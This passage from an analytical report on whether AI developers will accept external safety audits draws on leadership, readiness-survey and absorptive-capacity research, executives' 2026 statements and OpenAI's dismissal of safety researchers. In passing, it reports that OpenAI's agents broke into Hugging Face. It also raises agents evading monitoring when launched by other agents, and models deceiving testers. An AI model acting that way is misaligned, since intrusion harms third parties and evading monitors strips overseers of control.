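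The estimated effect of leadership on treatment through climate was smaller, at 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.59, so it could be substantial or close to zero. The same clinicians rated their managers and reported their own use of the treatments, so a general improvement in mood could have raised both the ratings and the reported use.

Trials of leadership training can show more about cause and effect. In the Leadership and Organizational Change for Implementation (LOCI) programme, managers receive ratings from their staff, attend workshops, make a plan and have regular coaching calls. Senior executives also meet the trainers to discuss how the organisation will help. Ane-Marthe Solheim Skar and colleagues (2022) introduced the programme to mental health clinics in Norway at different times, in random order. Staff ratings of their managers' leadership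 and of implementation climate rose after the training began. This trial supports the first half of the argument, that training can change leadership, but higher ratings do not show that patients received better treatment.

Williams and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 21 youth mental health clinics in the United States. Every clinic received training in measurement-based care, in which patients regularly complete short questionnaires and clinicians use the answers to adjust treatment. The researchers randomly assigned some of the clinics to receive the leadership programme LOCI as well. Clinicians in those clinics followed the method more closely, and their patients improved more. This is the strongest evidence here that leadership changes what an organisation does, because only the leadership programme differed between the two groups.

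But these clinics had already agreed to introduce the treatment, and the managers who received the training supervised clinicians directly. The trials are therefore evidence about something like absorption, and about middle managers more than chief executives. They do not show that favourable attitudes among top leaders make an organisation agree to a new practice, let alone to an inspection that could embarrass it.

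### Five executives and their companies

In the absence of statistical studies, statements by five AI executives between July and September 2026 offer a small test of whether leaders' attitudes predict adoption. Hassabis, the first to speak, proposed in July a US-led standards body to test frontier models. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by mid-September.

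Amodei made a more specific commitment on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on every frontier company to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei named METR as an example and said Anthropic was committing to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.

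Altman replied on X that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but did not outline a policy of his own, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A few days later he suggested that the leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Hassabis also expressed support for Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

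Zuckerberg made his clearest statement at the signing of the White House Accord on 29 September. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, he said that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Meta had been slower than its rivals to accept an earlier form of outside review. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House was still urging Meta to join a voluntary government programme to which OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models. But Meta had given METR access to its internal models earlier in the year, so it did not consistently oppose outside review.

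The table compares the statements with each company's public position on 3 December.

| Executive | What he supported | Promise about his own company | Position on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Yes, effective immediately | METR at work with close to employee-like access |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The same | Yes | Agreements with four assessors, on narrower terms |
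| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A standards body; later, Amodei's proposal | None beyond Google's signature on the Accord | No agreement announced |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Amodei's call; tests by rival developers | None beyond xAI's signature on the Accord | No agreement announced |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Layers of auditing and controls | Through the Accord | No agreement announced |

In August, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make benchmark results for private models more trustworthy (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The pilot is a way of running evaluations rather than an audit.

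In September, a forecaster could have predicted that only companies whose leaders had made a specific promise about their own company would sign by early December. That prediction would have been right in all five cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there are only five cases, the prediction is much easier to state in hindsight, and the companies differed in more than their leaders' attitudes. For example, OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, so OpenAI had more reason than Google to reassure the public.

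The same rule does not predict access. Altman had endorsed Amodei's wording, yet OpenAI's terms were much narrower. Their September statements offered one clue, since Amodei had described what the evaluators would do and named a possible assessor, while Altman had replied in a short post. More detailed promises may be more reliable because they are harder for a company to reinterpret later. However, two cases cannot establish this, and even Anthropic fell somewhat short. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz concludes that neither company has delivered fully employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

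OpenAI had also made two promises, the White House Accord and a stronger one from Altman. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the Accord when it announced its assessors in November. The Accord is weaker because it leaves the extent of the assessment open. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise and thinks the company was probably retreating from it. When a leader has made several promises, a forecaster should probably expect the company to meet the weakest one first.

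Altman's promise may also reveal less about his attitude than it seems to, since leaders with quite different attitudes may make the same promise if it brings commercial benefits. Amodei describes his strategy as a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a responsible practice because it helps Anthropic to recruit staff and win customers. A rival who cares little about audits could copy the promise for that reason. Amodei's motives are also open to question, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

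According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the name it used for Musk's company) had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. If all of them do so, leaders' earlier attitudes will explain little about which companies adopted an audit, although they might still explain the audits' terms. If only some do, researchers can check whether the companies whose leaders said most in September were the ones that met the deadline.

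### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October, about three weeks after Altman's promise. All three worked on safety or alignment, and two had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation.

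Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said the company told him that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

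OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account. They said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information and breached trust in ways that went beyond what their public letter described. They denied that the researchers were dismissed for raising safety concerns, and said many OpenAI researchers already work productively with outside organisations (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

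Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the former employees' accounts of what managers told them are difficult to check. Even if the former employees broke a legitimate rule, other employees may still have learned to avoid assessors. Nobody outside the investigation knows exactly which contact was acceptable, so a cautious employee may say as little as possible.

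The three asked OpenAI to explain clearly its rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz suggests treating those rules as an early test of the company's intentions. He also argues that statements in favour of openness are weak evidence, because OpenAI would make them whether or not it meant them. A leader who wanted to reassure staff would need to make a sacrifice, such as protecting an employee whose frankness had embarrassed the company.

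The dismissals were a mixed predictor of what OpenAI did next. Korbak and Balesni both feared that OpenAI would use them as a pretext to pull back from METR, but METR was among the assessors it announced in November. OpenAI's statement on 9 October that it was finalising contracts and would give details in the coming weeks proved accurate. Anyone who expected, because of the dismissals, that the company would restrict conversations between staff and assessors would have been broadly right. However, a general fear of leaks could explain both the dismissals and the restrictions, so the dismissals may not have caused the restrictions.

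### Managers, lawyers and boards

Chief executives rarely handle audits themselves. Staff below them find the records, choose which engineers are interviewed and decide how quickly to answer requests. In *Uncovering Middle Managers' Role in Healthcare Innovation Implementation* (2012), Sarah Birken, Shoou-Yih Daniel Lee and Bryan Weiner proposed that middle managers pass on and interpret information, connect strategy to daily work, and persuade staff that a change is worthwhile. Their theory comes from health care, but an AI developer needs people to do the same work. Korbak did some of this work for METR, and his departure removed someone who knew both the systems and the assessors.

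Lawyers can matter just as much because they help turn a promise into contract terms. They advise on which documents are privileged, what counts as confidential and who must approve a report. A lawyer who allows a damaging disclosure may take the blame, while few people will notice if a cautious clause makes an audit less informative. Litigation probably makes lawyers more cautious. California sued OpenAI at about the time the company announced its assessors, and a frank report on the company's controls could become evidence in such a case. Forecasters who can see a draft contract should therefore give it more weight than a chief executive's enthusiasm.

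Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wants developers to have a duty to fix the faults, with a clear division of responsibility for doing so. Boards would address the weakness she describes, because they have power over the chief executive and can insist on a response to an auditor's findings. Under the White House Accord, an independent committee of each company's board should oversee the auditors' reports and make sure the company deals with any problems, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The companies aim to have these committees meet by 31 January 2027. The committees' effect will depend on their actual power. At Meta, a committee would struggle to force through a change that Zuckerberg opposed, because he can outvote the other shareholders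 when they elect the board.

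## Measuring an organisation's readiness for change

An audit depends on many people besides the chief executive, so a forecaster also needs to consider organisational readiness for change. This is the staff's shared commitment to a specific change and their shared belief that they can carry it out. *A theory of organizational readiness for change* (Weiner, 2009) is an influential account of the causes and effects of readiness. It is about hospitals and clinics, and nobody appears to have tested the theory at an AI developer.

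### Weiner's theory

Commitment depends mainly on how much an organisation's members value the change, which Weiner calls change valence. They may think the change is urgent, expect it to solve a problem, or support it because colleagues they respect do. Their reasons can differ and still add to the organisation's commitment. At an AI developer, for example, a safety researcher might want an audit because she worries about the models, and a salesperson might want one because a large customer has asked for it.

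Weiner cites work by the psychologists Herscovitch and Meyer that distinguishes between employees who support a change because they want to, have to, or feel they ought to. Employees who wanted the change cooperated more and did more to persuade others. If the same is true of audits, staff at a developer that hires an auditor only to meet the White House Accord's deadline of 31 December will probably comply with requests but volunteer little.

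The belief that they can carry it out, which Weiner calls change efficacy, depends on how members answer three questions:

- Do we know what the change will take? Staff preparing for an audit need to know which records the auditors will want, whom they will interview and how long each step will last.
- Do we have the resources? These include people, money, equipment and information.
- Can we do it in our present situation? A team that could host auditors in a quiet month may not manage it just before a release, or while senior managers are arguing about whether the audit should happen at all.

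Believing you can carry out a change is different from believing it will do any good. Engineers might be sure they could host auditors smoothly but doubt that an audit would make the models safer. Their efficacy would be high, but their commitment would probably be low. Weiner does not expect efficacy and commitment to match exactly, but they usually rise and fall together, because people lose interest in things they expect to fail at, and people who dread a change tend to underrate their ability to make it.

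An organisation's culture and history affect readiness indirectly. For example, if an earlier assessor wasted staff's time, they may expect less benefit from the next one and doubt that the company can manage the visit. Weiner thinks members are more likely to share the same view when they talk to each other, have been through similar changes, and hear consistent messages from their leaders. OpenAI's staff received mixed messages in autumn 2026, when the company dismissed three safety researchers soon after its chief executive had promised access for evaluators. Weiner's theory implies that the dismissals made shared readiness harder to build, whatever the reason for them.

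When readiness is high, Weiner expects people to be more willing to start the change, work harder at it, persist after setbacks and do more than their jobs require, so they should use the new practice skilfully and consistently. One of his examples is a registry for tracking patients with diabetes. Staff at a ready health centre would use it well and regularly, while staff at an unready one would use it occasionally, mostly to comply. Similarly, an engineer at a ready AI developer might tell auditors about a near miss they had not heard of, instead of only answering their questions.

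Even a very ready organisation can fail to benefit from a badly designed change. A developer's staff could cooperate fully with an audit that is too narrow to find the main danger, which would be a case of means–ends decoupling. Members can also misjudge what they can do. Weiner expects their confidence to be a better guide when it comes from direct experience, but few people at AI developers have been through an audit yet.

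The theory best suits changes that many people have to make together. A doctor can start advising patients to stop smoking without waiting for colleagues, so the doctor's own attitude matters most. An audit requires several departments to act at the same time, and one reluctant department can delay it.

### Readiness, resources and the choice of change

Weiner argues that readiness always concerns a specific change. A hospital with an adventurous culture, good working relationships and a history of successful projects could be ready to introduce electronic medical records but not a new appointment system. Similarly, an AI developer's staff might be ready to let outsiders test a model but not to show them how managers decided to release it. A survey would therefore need to describe the audit's scope and the auditors' access before asking about readiness. Otherwise the answers would be hard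 to interpret, because some respondents might imagine a few weeks of queries and others several years of unrestricted inspection.

Other researchers define readiness more structurally, partly or wholly by an organisation's money, staff, equipment and information. The R=MC² model, for example, treats capacity as part of readiness. Weiner prefers to separate the two. In his theory, resources matter because members consider them when judging whether they can carry out the change. Two organisations with the same resources can get different results because one may organise its resources better.

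The choice between these views affects what a forecaster can measure. Outsiders can find out roughly how much money a developer has raised and how many safety researchers it employs, but they can't see what its staff believe. Using resources as a substitute would do little to explain why only some of the largest AI developers have signed agreements, since all of them could probably afford an audit.

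### The main questionnaires

Weiner also described what a good readiness questionnaire would look like. Its questions would name the change and cover the whole organisation, not just the respondent. They would measure commitment and efficacy but not their causes, such as how much people value the change. The efficacy questions would fit the change closely but still be usable elsewhere. In 2009, he thought no existing questionnaire met all these conditions.

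Weiner then helped develop a questionnaire that comes close, Organizational Readiness for Implementing Change (ORIC), which he published with Christopher Shea and other colleagues in 2014. Two older questionnaires are also common in health care. Researchers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, developed the Organizational Readiness to Change Assessment (ORCA). Researchers at Texas Christian University (TCU) developed the TCU Organizational Readiness for Change scale for addiction treatment programmes.

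The table compares the three. It draws on a review of readiness questionnaires, *Unpacking organizational readiness for change* (Miake-Lye, Delevan and colleagues, 2020), and on two works about ORCA. *The relationship between baseline Organizational Readiness to Change Assessment subscale scores* (Hagedorn and Heideman, 2010) includes ORCA's questions in full, and *Predicting implementation from organizational readiness for change* (Helfrich, Blevins and colleagues, 2011) describes a plan for testing it thoroughly.

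| | ORIC | ORCA | TCU scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 items | 74 or 77 items, depending on the version | 116 items, with separate versions for directors and staff |
| Subscales | Change commitment; change efficacy | 19 subscales in three groups: evidence for the change, organisational context, and plans for carrying it out | Four areas: motivation for change, resources, staff attributes and organisational climate |
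| Sample item | "People who work here want to implement this change" | Staff members "are receptive to change in clinical processes" | From a version for medical settings: whether the unit needs guidance on services for patients' alcohol and drug problems |
| Evidence of reliability | Its developers found support for the two-part structure, testing it on students and on 311 staff of international non-governmental organisations | Generally good in 80 responses from three VA projects, but the questions on resources did not fit any of the three groups | Mixed: some favourable results, but several of the scales proved unreliable in later studies |

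A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. For example, people who strongly agree with one statement about commitment should tend to agree with the others. A reliable questionnaire may still predict nothing, just as a tape measure gives consistent heights that don't help much in predicting who will pass an exam.

ORIC is the closest to Weiner's theory and the easiest to adapt. A surveyor could replace "this change" with a description of an audit, and busy engineers could finish it in a few minutes. But a low score would not explain why readiness was low. ORCA would be more useful for finding the cause because it measures leaders, staff, resources and plans separately, although Weiner would count many of these as causes of readiness rather than readiness itself. ORCA would also need heavy rewriting. For example, one subscale covers whether patients would accept the new practice,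 and AI developers have no exact equivalent of patients.

Users of these questionnaires often rewrite them. Miake-Lye and colleagues examined 29 uses of readiness questionnaires, which ranged from 9 to 134 items. Both the shortest and the longest were adaptations of the TCU scale. The researchers had hoped to combine the best parts of existing questionnaires into a master version, but found that most questions were too specific to their original setting. One modified version of the TCU scale, for example, asked whether many counsellors followed the twelve-step theory of Alcoholics Anonymous. The researchers concluded that the field has no gold standard.

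They also sorted all 1,370 questions by subject. About 68% concerned conditions inside the organisation, and only 6% concerned external factors such as laws. An AI developer facing a legal deadline could therefore get the same score as one facing none, even though the deadline might determine whether it accepts an audit.

### When an average hides disagreement

Because readiness is a shared belief, a good average score is not enough. Weiner argues that if members disagree widely, the organisation has no shared readiness to measure. Researchers therefore check how far respondents agree before they treat the average as a fact about the group. A common measure is r_wg, an index of agreement within a group, which Lawrence James, Robert Demaree and Gerrit Wolf proposed in 1984. For a single question it is:

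r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the group's answers, which measures how widely they spread around their average, and σ² is the variance expected if people answered at random. On a five-point scale where every answer is equally likely, σ² is (5² − 1)/12, or 2. An index of 1 means that everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means that people agreed no more than they would by answering at random.

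Suppose two AI developers each ask five employees to rate their company's readiness for an audit from 1 to 5.

| | Ratings | Average | Variance (s²) | r_wg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 4, 4, 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Team B | 5, 5, 2, 5, 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

In team A, the ratings differ from the average by 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The squares of these differences add up to 2, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of people) gives a variance of 0.5. The index is then 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. In team B, the squares add up to 8, so the variance is 2 and the index is 0. Researchers often require an index of at least 0.70 before they use a group's average, so they could report a readiness of 4 for team A but not for team B.

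Team B's ratings are still informative. If the person who answered 2 is the lawyer who has to approve every document, the audit may fail even if the others are keen. Weiner suggests that when members disagree, researchers can study readiness in smaller units, such as departments, or try to explain the disagreement itself. At an AI developer, knowing that the safety team is eager for an audit and the product team dreads it would be more useful than knowing their average rating.

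With only five respondents, one answer can change the index a great deal. If the person in team B who gave a 2 had given a 4, the index would have risen from 0 to 0.6. The index also depends on what counts as a random answer. People tend to be polite about their employers, so even careless answers may cluster near the top of the scale. A commonly used allowance for a slight tendency of this kind lowers σ² from 2 to 1.34 and team A's index to 0.63, below the usual cut-off.

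### Conflicting evidence on prediction

A readiness score is useful to a forecaster only if it has predictive validity, meaning that it helps to forecast what the organisation does later. *Organizational readiness for change* (Caci, Nyantakyi et al., 2025) reviewed 47 health care studies that measured readiness along with at least one other factor. Most examined which factors, such as job satisfaction or years of experience, were associated with higher readiness. Only three looked at what might strengthen, weaken or explain a link between readiness and implementation. The reviewers concluded that researchers should reconsider the assumption that readiness influences implementation.

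Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether an organisation's readiness for change is linked to adoption. At VA facilities, researchers found that none of the subscales of the ORCA questionnaire predicted whether a facility introduced services designed for American Indian and Alaska Native veterans. In addiction treatment, researchers found that parts of a version of the TCU scale were associated with the adoption of research-backed treatments. The two questionnaires are based on different theories and measure different things, so it is hard to tell whether readiness mattered only in addiction treatment or whether the TCU scale measured something more relevant.

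Another study in the review gave even less support for using readiness to predict adoption. Chang and colleagues (2023) used ORIC at nine clinics for children with rheumatic diseases, which were introducing a formal process for moving teenagers to adult care. The clinics that were still preparing scored highest, while those that had started and those that had given up scored low.

Only 11 people answered the questionnaire, and some clinics had already started or withdrawn when they did, so the scores were not forecasts and do not show that readiness prevents action. Staff who had started may have scored lower because they had learned how hard the work was. If so, readiness scores could mislead anyone comparing AI developers, because a company that has never hosted an auditor might score higher than one whose staff have spent a month answering an auditor's questions.

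### Nine addiction clinics

Better evidence comes from prospective studies, in which researchers measure readiness first and the outcome afterwards. Hagedorn and Heideman did this with nine VA addiction clinics that had volunteered for a training programme on preventing hepatitis. The programme recommended eight practices, such as testing every new patient for hepatitis C. Six weeks before the training, each clinic's team leader completed the parts of ORCA on evidence and context. The same leaders later reported which of the eight practices their clinics were using.

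The researchers put four clinics with at least six practices in a "high" group and the other five in a "low" group. They compared the groups' readiness scores using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. A value of 0.8 or more is usually considered large.

| ORCA subscale | Cohen's d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patients would accept the change | 2.15 | 0.33 to 3.50 |
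| Leaders' culture | 2.09 | 0.13 to 3.50 |
| Clinical experience supports the change | 1.26 | −0.29 to 2.54 |
| Leaders' behaviour | 1.12 | −0.54 to 2.48 |
| Research supports the change | 1.01 | −0.48 to 2.27 |
| Staff culture | 0.82 | −0.76 to 2.19 |
| Goals and feedback | 0.61 | −0.92 to 1.99 |
| Opinion leaders support change | −0.18 | −1.59 to 1.27 |
| General resources | −0.94 | −2.31 to 0.67 |

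Seven of the nine differences are in the expected direction, but only the first two have confidence intervals that exclude zero. The intervals are wide because the study included few clinics. Comparing nine subscales also made it more likely that one or two would stand out by chance.

The clinics that did less reported having more resources, the opposite of what was expected. The published averages and spreads imply a smaller gap of about −0.5, and either figure could easily be due to chance. Hagedorn and Heideman suggest that some leaders had resources but did not care enough about hepatitis to use them, or had too little experience to know how much the work would take. Both explanations fit Weiner's distinction between capacity and readiness.

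A bigger problem is that two of the four "high" clinics already used six or more of the practices before the training. Their leaders' high scores may have reflected what the clinics were already doing. On average, the "high" clinics added 2.25 practices and the "low" ones 1.4, a much less striking difference. The researchers considered sorting the clinics by improvement, but decided against it because that would have classed two of the most advanced clinics as poor performers. They describe their findings as preliminary.

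### Ten Swedish labour wards

Sjöberg, Ramö Isgren and colleagues (2026), in *Associations between organizational readiness and implementation fidelity in national implementation*, studied ten labour wards that were introducing a digital version of the World Health Organization's Labour Care Guide, a tool for recording the progress of a birth. Between training and the official launch, 282 staff completed E-Ready 2.0, a Swedish questionnaire for digital changes in health care with a maximum score of 133. The researchers then checked 750 randomly chosen birth records, 25 from each ward at each of three, six and nine months, to measure how much of the expected information staff had entered. This was a clear improvement on asking team leaders how well they had done.

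The main outcome was how fully staff recorded the guide's core items, which covered supportive care and shared decisions. The researchers grouped the wards by average readiness and reported that staff on wards with higher readiness recorded these items more fully (p < 0.001). This p-value means that if readiness and recording were unrelated, the probability of a difference at least this large would be below 0.1%.

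| Wards | Average readiness | Core items recorded: published median | Core items recorded: simple average across wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three highest | 102–109 | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| Four in the middle | 98–99 | 83.5% | 85.0% |
| Three lowest | 88–96 | 81.6% | 79.2% |

The evidence is weaker than the study's p-value suggests. The published medians can be reproduced exactly by counting each member of staff who answered the questionnaire as a separate case and giving them their ward's average for record-keeping. But the study had only ten wards, and 38 answers from one ward are not 38 independent pieces of evidence about how that ward keeps records. Across the ten wards, the correlation between average readiness and average recording of core items is about 0.48, with a p-value of about 0.16. A correlation that strong would be useful to a forecaster if it were real, but ten wards are too few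 to rule out chance.

The pattern was also less regular than the three groups suggest. One of the most ready wards recorded about 81% of the core items, less than any of the four wards in the middle group. Most of the difference came from the three least ready wards, so the questionnaire may be better at identifying wards likely to fall behind than at ranking the rest.

Only 31% of eligible staff responded, and the rate varied from 11% to 56% between wards. The researchers also measured how much staff wrote down but not how accurate it was. A study of AI audits could have the same problem if it counted the documents a developer handed over without checking whether they were the ones the auditors needed.

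### Swedish nurses and an app for parents

A second Swedish study found less support for readiness as a predictor of adoption. Fagerström, Festin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring organizational readiness for the early adoption of a digital obesity prevention*, followed 83 nurses at 37 child health centres that were introducing MINISTOP, an app that helps parents prevent obesity in young children. The nurses completed an earlier version of E-Ready just after an introductory meeting. Over the next 19 weeks, the researchers counted how many families each nurse registered for the app.

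The median nurse registered two families, and 34 of the nurses registered none. The researchers tested each of the questionnaire's six dimensions separately, adjusting for the number of children's health visits each nurse carried out, the nurse's experience and the time of year the centre started. None of the dimensions had a statistically significant relationship with registrations.

Two measures came close to statistical significance. For each additional point on a ten-point scale of readiness among colleagues, nurses registered about 10% more families (p = 0.05, just short of the researchers' threshold). The estimate for working conditions, which include time, staff and training, was similar (p = 0.08). Both measures were significant in analyses with fewer adjustments. The analysis treated nurses at the same centre as independent, which may have made the results look more precise than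 they were. On the other hand, 19 weeks may have been too short for slower centres to start.

A much simpler measure, the number of visits a nurse carried out with children of the right age, did predict registrations. Each extra visit was associated with about 4% more registrations, presumably because it gave the nurse another chance to offer the app. Similarly, an AI developer that frequently releases models could give outsiders more occasions to ask for access, whatever its staff think of audits.

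The six dimensions were also only weakly or moderately related to each other. For example, nurses who felt able to use the app were hardly more likely than others to feel that managers supported it (a correlation of 0.08). Fagerström and colleagues therefore question whether readiness is a single thing. If it isn't, a total score may combine strengths and weaknesses with quite different effects.

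### What the scores can forecast

Other prospective studies have had mixed results. Fagerström and colleagues describe one by Van Houtven and colleagues on a programme to support veterans' caregivers. Managers' readiness did not predict which organisations adopted the programme within a year, but among those that did, the readier ones adopted it sooner. Peracca and colleagues found that readier Veterans Affairs facilities were more likely to adopt a dermatology app, and Bast and colleagues found that readier schools followed a smoking prevention programme more closely.

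These studies suggest that readiness may have a modest effect on how soon or how well an organisation carries out a change. Like the leadership trials, they are much weaker evidence about whether it agrees to one. The addiction clinics had already volunteered, the labour wards had joined a trial, and the company that ran the child health centres had decided to introduce the app at all of them. ORCA's developers intended it for organisations that have already agreed to a change. For AI developers, the corresponding question would be which companies with signed agreements will cooperate well with their assessors, not which company will sign next.

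Even this comparison overstates the similarity to audits, because none of these changes involved outsiders who might publish something embarrassing. A nurse who doubts an app can choose not to offer it, but an AI engineer who distrusts an audit may fear for the company's reputation or their own job. This fear could matter more than anything the existing questionnaires measure, or it could make people answer them less honestly.

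### Why the measurements are weak

Of the 47 studies Caci and colleagues reviewed, 40 measured readiness only once. But readiness can change as staff leave, priorities shift or early problems appear. At OpenAI, for example, a survey in September 2026 would have missed any effect of the dismissals. Researchers who measure readiness only once cannot tell whether a poor result means the score was wrong or conditions changed afterwards.

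Four of the studies measured readiness only after the change, which is worse because people who know how a project turned out may adjust their memory of how it began. Evaluators of the Safer Patients Initiative, a British hospital programme, asked staff to look back in this way. Helfrich and colleagues attribute the danger to the halo effect, in which a general impression of something influences judgements about its particular qualities. In experiments, researchers have changed how team members rated their teamwork by changing what they heard about their performance. Someone at an AI developer who knows that an audit went well will probably remember the company as ready for it.

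The team leaders at the addiction clinics reported both readiness and results, so their mood could have affected both, as in the study of leadership at children's clinics. Helfrich and colleagues cite estimates that this and other effects of using a single method account for 18% to 26% of the variation in survey measures, although researchers disagree about the size of the problem. Some of the most impressive results have this weakness. In one study, readiness explained 47% of the variation in short-term quality improvement at heart surgery programmes, but the researchers measured both afterwards and relied on participants to report the results.

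Home-made questionnaires make studies difficult to combine. In 11 of the 47 studies in the review, the researchers wrote their own questions, adapted them from other surveys or did not clearly report what they had used. One team asked only whether emergency department staff were "receptive" to a new telemedicine programme. A question like that may suit its purpose, but nobody can tell whether a high score on it means the same as a high score on ORIC.

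Readiness scores can also depend on who answers the survey. Several studies in the review found that directors or other leaders reported higher readiness than their staff, although many others found no difference between job roles. On the Swedish labour wards, doctors gave higher scores than midwives, who provide most of the care. An AI developer's head of policy might likewise be more optimistic about an audit than the engineers who would have to retrieve the records. Hagedorn and Heideman had relied on team leaders' answers, so in a later round of training they surveyed all clinic staff, but many knew nothing about the project and few replied. They then planned to survey at least three people from each team that would do the work, immediately after the team's training.

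A better test at AI developers could borrow from these attempts. Researchers would describe a specific audit to the people in each department who would have to support it, and survey them before the assessors arrived and again during the audit. The assessors, not the developer, would record the results, such as how many requests for information the developer met on time and how many confirmed problems it fixed. As with the leadership scales, however, a developer could refuse to allow the survey.

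## Prior practice and the capacity to use audit findings

A readiness survey needs a developer's permission, but much of a developer's record with outside testers is already public. A developer that has let outsiders test its systems before may be more likely to accept an audit, and one that has dealt with their findings may also be better able to act on an audit's findings.

### From a finding to a fix

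Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal set out the best-known theory of how companies learn from outsiders in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. A company without its own chemists, for example, may not even notice a rival's process, let alone judge whether it is worth copying. Knowledge also has to reach the people who can use it, so a firm can employ experts and still learn little if they never talk to its engineers.

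In a 2002 review of the research, Shaker Zahra and Gerard George divided the process of using outside knowledge into four steps: acquire, assimilate, transform and exploit. Suppose auditors find that a developer's system for monitoring its AI agents for dangerous behaviour misses any agent launched by another agent. To acquire this finding, the developer has to obtain the details and see why they matter. If it has no safety team, the report may go to the legal department, which checks it for trade secrets and files it without recognising the safety problem.

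To assimilate the finding, staff have to understand it by reproducing the gap and working out how many agents ran unmonitored. Without good logs, they can't tell whether the problem lasted a week or a year. To transform the finding, they combine it with what the company already believed. If an earlier risk assessment relied on the monitoring system to argue that a model was safe to use, someone has to re-examine that argument. If the people who write risk assessments rarely speak to the engineers, the company may fix the system without updating the assessment. To exploit the finding, an engineer extends the monitoring, tests it and makes the test routine. If nobody is responsible for the fix, staff may put product work first and never finish it.

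Zahra and George called the first two steps potential capacity and the last two realised capacity, and suggested looking at the ratio of realised to potential capacity. For example, a developer that understands 20 findings and fixes 5 has a ratio of 25%, while one that understands 6 and fixes 5 has a ratio of 83%. The first developer needs more people to carry out fixes, while the second may need more people who can understand what auditors tell it.

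Organisations may not follow the steps in order. Gergana Todorova and Boris Durisin argued in 2007 that firms assimilate knowledge that fits their existing ideas and transform those ideas only when the knowledge doesn't fit. A firm might therefore be able to act on a finding about a missing log entry without rethinking anything, but might have to rethink a lot if an audit found evidence that a model deceives its testers.

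Absorptive capacity is also hard to measure. Peter Lane, Balaji Koka and Seemantini Pathak reviewed 289 papers on the subject in 2006 and criticised the common practice of measuring it by research spending. That measure would be little use for comparing the leading AI developers, which all spend heavily on research. The theory also mostly concerns knowledge that companies want, such as a better manufacturing process. Managers may prefer not to know what an audit finds, so a developer could have the capacity to use a finding and still choose not to.

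### Why one certificate tends to follow another

Factories provide the best evidence that accepting one outside check predicts accepting another. ISO 9001 is an international standard for managing quality, and ISO 14001 is one for managing effects on the environment. A company that wants a certificate writes down its procedures, follows them and pays an outside auditor to check. In *Lean and Green?* (2001), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied 17,499 American manufacturing sites, using data from 1991 to 1996. They found that sites that had adopted the ISO 9000 standards, which include ISO 9001, were more likely to adopt ISO 14001.

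Experience could explain this pattern by making the second audit cheaper. Both standards require document control, internal checks and a procedure for correcting faults, so a company with one certificate has already done some of the work for the other. In 2006, Nicole Darnall and Daniel Edwards found supporting evidence in a small sample of American facilities, where those with stronger management capabilities beforehand spent less on adopting an environmental management system.

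The other explanation is that some lasting trait, such as good management or demanding customers, leads a company to seek both certificates. Liston-Heyes and Heyes, in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, combined 20 years of published studies and found that exporting encourages firms to adopt the standard, even after correcting for substantial publication bias. If foreign customers also ask for ISO 9001, exporters will tend to hold both certificates whether or not the first made the second easier to get.

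Companies that already perform well may also be more likely to seek certification. Iñaki Heras, Gavin Dick and Martí Casadesús compared 400 companies certified to ISO 9000 with 400 uncertified ones in 2002. The certified companies were more profitable, but they had been more profitable before certification too.

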